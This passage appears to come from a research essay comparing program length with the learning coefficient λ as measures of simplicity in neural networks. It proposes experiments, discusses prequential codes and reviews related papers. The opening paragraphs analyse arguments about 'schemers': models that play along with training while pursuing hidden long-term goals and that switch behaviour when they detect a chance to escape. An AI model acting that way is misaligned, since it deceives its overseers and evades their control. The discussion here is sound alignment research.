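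But the toy model omits the schemer's need to identify what training rewards, which it must do to perform well. If it uses a separate pointer for this, training fixes those 100 weights just as it does in the other model, and the schemer loses its advantage. It keeps the advantage only if it can work out the objective using knowledge and reasoning that the network needs anyway. As Carlsmith suggests, the schemer may also need extra weights for deciding to play along, and these add to λ if the training loss depends on them.

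The second premise is that training favours simple solutions. If simplicity means description length, this premise requires a reason to think that random weights resemble random programs. If it means λ, a theorem supports the premise for the Bayesian posterior, but doesn't show that SGD behaves like the posterior. The theorem also helps only if the solutions fix different numbers of weights in training, and two schemers with different ultimate goals may well have the same λ.

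The premise that some simple goals are unwanted changes the most when λ replaces description length. Under description length, the goal's content matters, and strong selection should produce the simplest long-term goal, even one as unrelated to training as maximising hydrogen. Under λ, selection does not favour simpler goals for a schemer, because the weights that encode its goal are free to vary. Which goal it ends up with depends on how much of the prior each goal occupies. For a model fine-tuned after pretraining, a more realistic prior is centred on the pretrained weights, so the likely goals would be those that pretraining had already made easy to reach. Carlsmith observes that salience in training could just as well favour the intended goal.

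Belrose and Pope argue that training is biased against schemers. They say networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. If no such sign appears in training, this switch in behaviour adds nothing to λ. The objection can still be right, but it then concerns the constant term, where the switch takes many bits if only a small share of weight settings would produce it.

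The intended goal must also produce the right behaviour in situations that training never tested. This takes no further bits if the weights that training fixes already produce that behaviour, but otherwise the intended goal has a penalty in the constant term too.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how these amounts compare. Suppose a schemer saves the 100-weight pointer, needs 60 separately determined weights for its extra reasoning, and has dormant plans that take 200 bits. Its λ is lower by 20, which saves about 400 bits at a million examples, so its net advantage is about 200 bits. If the extra reasoning takes 120 weights instead, its λ is higher by 10, and it has a net disadvantage of about 400 bits. Nobody has measured any of these numbers in a real model.

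## Tests that could separate the two measures

The quantity λ log n is a description length in the code that Urdshals and colleagues built from the network's weight volumes. If an experimenter measures description length in that code, the two measures agree by construction. A test that could separate them has to use a description length from a different code, such as the length of the shortest program in a language chosen before any training.

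### Finding an independent length

For small rules, exhaustive search can find the shortest program. There are about two billion strings of at most 30 bits, and a computer can run each one with a time limit and keep the shortest that gives the right outputs.

The choice of language can change which of two rules counts as simpler, and the networks' behaviour is a poor guide to which language to use. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), which compares logical complexity with ease of learning, cites simulations in which Carcassi and Szymanik tried to recover a learner's internal language from the categories it learned. They succeeded in well under 1% of simulated experiments. An experimenter should therefore choose several languages in advance and use only pairs of rules that have the same order of complexity in all of them.

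Nobody can search for the shortest program that matches a large network, so researchers use stand-ins such as compressed size, the number of bits the trained weights take up after rounding or pruning. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, object that compressed size grows with the number of weights, however little the network has learned. A billion-weight network trained on a few examples must have a short description, but rounding its weights can only shrink it so far. Compressed size and λ also both depend on how much the loss rises when the weights move, so their correlation in the Pythia models is weak evidence about program length.

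A prequential code avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, coding each block with a network trained on the earlier ones, and the receiver repeats the training. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that this method compresses data very well with deep networks.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels, each from one of ten classes. The first 100 labels take log₂ 10 bits each, or 332 bits. If the next 900 take one bit each and the last 9,000 take 0.3 bits each, the total is about 3,930 bits. The final network could encode all the labels at 0.25 bits each, or 2,500 bits. Researchers usually attribute the difference, about 1,430 bits, to the network itself.

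Qiu and colleagues point out that this subtraction does not give an actual code for the network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that it can also give a figure that is too low, because both totals are only upper bounds. If the shortest possible codes took 3,500 and 1,500 bits, the network's description length would be about 2,000 bits.

The prequential length also depends on the optimizer, which is a more serious problem for these tests. A lower learning rate may delay the fall in loss and lengthen the code, even if the network reaches the same solution. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the length depends on the learning algorithm but includes no penalty for model complexity. Switching to an ideal Bayesian learner doesn't help, because its prequential code length is the free energy, which again includes the λ log n term.

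In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) strengthen the case for the subtraction by proving that, under certain conditions, its expected value is at least the expected description length of the trained weights. But for training without randomness, they define that length as the negative logarithm of the probability that training produces those weights when the inputs are fixed and the labels vary. Solutions that training often reaches are then short by definition, so this length can't be used to test whether training favours short solutions.

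Their conditions also exclude networks that underfit or memorise too strongly. Across 540 image classifiers, the prequential difference correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. In a second set of 99 networks, the difference was negative for three that had barely fitted their data.

Qiu and colleagues propose a code with fewer of these faults. A student network generates candidate training examples, a stronger teacher picks among them, and the code records only the picks. A pick takes many bits only where the student and teacher disagree. For language models with a good balance of model size and training data, the code takes about one bit per weight. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prequential estimates are typically several times larger than estimates from this code, though the two correlate well. The receiver has to rebuild the student by repeating its training,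 so the optimizer still affects the code's length.

For these reasons, the tests below compare λ with program length in a small language, and treat prequential length as a measure of how fast a network learns.

### Changing the data but not the rules

Suppose two rules, A and B, give the same answers on every training example. An experimenter then adds a new kind of example on which the rules still agree. To fit the new examples, a network that uses rule A must set 20 more weights precisely, while a network that uses rule B needs no further precision.

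The experimenter then trains 100 networks on each dataset and checks which rule they follow on inputs where the rules disagree. The shortest programs haven't changed and both rules still fit perfectly, so program length predicts no change. But A's λ has risen by 10, which at 10,000 examples lowers its posterior odds by about 133 bits. If SGD behaves at all like the posterior, fewer networks should learn A.

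The examples have to be new because changing the frequency of existing ones doesn't affect the exact λ. Murfet and Troiani's formula for noisy programs shows why. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways a single misreading of entry i spoils the output on input x. Up to a factor of two, the second derivative of the loss with respect to entries i and j is the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs. Changing the frequencies only changes the weights in this average, so the number of independent directions in which the loss is curved stays the same unless some input appears or disappears. The new examples must also be reasonably common, since Chen and Murfet showed that estimates of λ can miss rare patterns.

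The main confound is that the new examples change the gradients from the first training step and may simply make A slower to learn. A control dataset can help if it adds examples that slow A by a similar amount when networks learn A alone, but raise λ equally for both rules. If preferences shift by the same amount with the control dataset, λ does not explain the shift.

### A short solution against a tolerant one

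Murfet and Troiani's noisy programs allow a direct test of length against error tolerance. Suppose program S uses ten entries, each with one possible wrong value, and any misreading makes the output wrong. Program T uses 14 entries, but because of the extra four, it still gives the right output after any single misreading of the other ten. With the contributions worked out earlier, λ is 10/2 = 5 for S and 10/4 + 4/2 = 4.5 for T.

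If each entry takes two bits, S is eight bits shorter. A prior based on program length therefore favours S by 256 to 1, at any sample size. According to the free energy formula, the odds in favour of T grow as n^(1/2), or tenfold between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. (If the training labels contain no noise, both values of λ double and the odds grow a hundredfold.)

The experimenter samples the posterior at several sample sizes n and plots the log odds between the two programs against log n. Program length predicts a flat line, while λ predicts a line whose slope is the difference between the programs' λ values. Measuring the slope is more informative than checking which program is more probable at one sample size, because constant terms shift the line up or down without changing its slope.

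The sampler is a possible confound because it may stay close to whichever program it starts from. Starting half the runs at each program would reveal this. Repeating the contest with SGD adds another confound, because SGD's random steps may favour solutions where the loss is flat, and the loss is flatter around a program that corrects errors than around one that doesn't. SGD could then favour T at every sample size for reasons unrelated to the λ log n term, so the slope would again be the important measurement.

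The numbers above are invented, so this test still lacks a suitable pair of programs. A real test would need two programs whose full values of λ are known, where the shorter program has the larger λ.

### Reversing the order with a new architecture

An experimenter can also make use of λ's dependence on the architecture, by training two architectures on the same task.

Suppose each input shows ten panels and a separate picture. Rule A applies the same test to every panel, and that test takes 60 weights. Rule B applies many different tests to the picture, and together they take 400 weights. The two rules give the same answer on every training input. A program for A is shorter in any reasonable language, because it needs only 60 numbers and a loop, while a program for B needs 400 numbers.

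If the network has separate weights for each panel, rule A needs 600 weights. Assuming that the data determine each weight separately and the loss is quadratic in all of them, λ is 300 for A and 200 for B. If the panels share their weights, A needs only 60 weights, and its λ falls to 30 while B's stays at 200. Program length predicts that networks prefer A in both architectures, whereas λ predicts that they prefer B when the weights are separate and A when they are shared.

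The architecture needs a way to switch off the rule it doesn't use, for instance by setting a single output weight to zero. Otherwise all the weights of the unused rule have to stay near zero, which adds to λ and may remove the difference.

Prequential length also depends on the learner, so it could reverse along with λ. This design therefore separates λ from program length but not from ease of learning. Sharing weights lowers A's λ, and it also makes A faster to learn because the shared weights receive gradients from all ten panels at once.

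### Agents with two goals

The same display could show an agent which of two doors leads to a reward, which would bring the test closer to arguments about goals. In training, rules A and B always indicate the same door, so an agent that follows either rule has zero regret. After training, the experimenter shows displays for which the rules indicate different doors and records which door each agent chooses.

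To separate speed from simplicity, the experimenter first trains some agents on each rule alone, scrambling the other rule's part of the display, and counts the episodes until they earn 90% of the possible reward. The experimenter then multiplies the input for one rule by a constant s, which changes how fast agents learn that rule. Under plain gradient descent, each first-layer weight on that input changes s times as fast and affects the output s times as much, so the rule's contribution grows about s² times as fast. But λ stays the same, because rescaling is a smooth change of coordinates.

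By choosing suitable scales, the experimenter can make either rule about four times as fast to learn as the other in each architecture. This gives four conditions:

| Panel weights | Faster rule when learned alone | Program length predicts | λ predicts | Speed predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | A | A | A | A |
| Shared | B | A | A | B |
| Separate | A | A | B | A |
| Separate | B | A | B | B |

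The rescaling does change the constant term. If B's inputs are four times larger in one condition than in another, each of its 400 weights needs two more bits of precision, for a total of 800 bits. The smaller of the two gaps in λ, 100, amounts to about 2,000 bits at a million episodes if one unit of regret counts as one unit of loss. λ should therefore still determine where the posterior concentrates.

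With 100 agents in each condition, the experimenter can compare the 200 agents with shared weights against the 200 with separate weights. At the 5% significance level, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points in the share of agents that follow rule A, such as 57% against 43%. With 15 agents per condition, about as many as Elliott and colleagues trained at each setting of their gridworld, the difference would have to be about 34 points. With 400 per condition, seven points would be enough. Each trained agent counts once, even if it is tested on a thousand displays, because more displays only show more reliably which rule that agent follows.

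The experimenter also has to check that the values of λ differ as planned. They can train reference agents to follow one rule by including some episodes where the rules disagree, then estimate each agent's λ on the ordinary training episodes. In the gridworld, estimates for the most complex policy had a standard deviation of 85 between runs. With the same spread, 15 reference agents per rule could detect a gap of about 87, slightly less than the planned 100. But the gridworld estimates varied more when they used only episodes in which two policies both had zero regret. If the standard deviation were 170, detecting the planned gap would take about 45 agents per rule.

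If a fourfold difference in learning speed leads nearly every agent to follow the faster rule, it will hide any effect of λ. A further pair of conditions, in which both rules take equally long to learn separately, would be the most sensitive to λ. Even then, one rule may slow the learning of the other when the network learns both together.

Another check is to continue training the reference agents only on cases where the rules agree. If agents that began with B drift to A when A has the lower λ, and agents that began with A drift to B when B has the lower λ, the speed of initial learning can't explain the drift. If no agents drift, the result is hard to interpret, because SGD may be unable to leave a flat region even if the posterior would shift away from it.

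### The nearest existing experiments

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of description length in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. Each image also had a colour, which was an easy but less reliable clue, and a small watermark, which was more reliable but required memorising a set of patterns.

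They predicted that a network would switch to a more complex clue once there was enough data for the clue's better fit to outweigh its greater length. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976. As expected, using more watermark patterns delayed the switch to the watermark.

Marty and colleagues measured each clue's length with a prequential code, training the same kind of network on data in which only that clue was informative. As they explain, a simple model in this sense is one that can be learned from few examples. Their result shows that how fast networks learn each clue separately predicts which one they use when several are available, but not that program length explains that speed.

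λ would also predict switches like these. With a fixed difference in length, the dataset size at the switch is inversely proportional to the difference in loss, so a loss difference ten times smaller delays the switch tenfold. In the earlier example with a difference of 45 in λ, reducing the loss difference from 0.01 to 0.001 moves the switch from about 48,600 examples to about 599,000, a factor of 12.3. Marty and colleagues acknowledge noise in their estimates of both the switching points and the lengths, so their correlation can't distinguish 10 from 12.3.

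*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines agents that go to the corner instead of the cheese. It proves that training for approximately the highest expected reward can produce an agent with the wrong goal if situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. Approximately minimising the agent's worst-case expected regret provably prevents this. The argument requires the wrong goal to lose little reward in training, but not to be simpler. A test of simplicity should therefore exclude all situations that distinguish the goals from training, so that a small difference in reward can't explain the outcome.

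Elliott and colleagues estimated λ for competing policies, but most of their training settings gave the policies different regret. The parentheses experiment in *Patterning* avoided this problem, but it left the exact λ unchanged and had no control for learning speed. Repeating the experiment with strings absent from the original data and a control set that slows learning equally would make it a test of changed data like the one described above.
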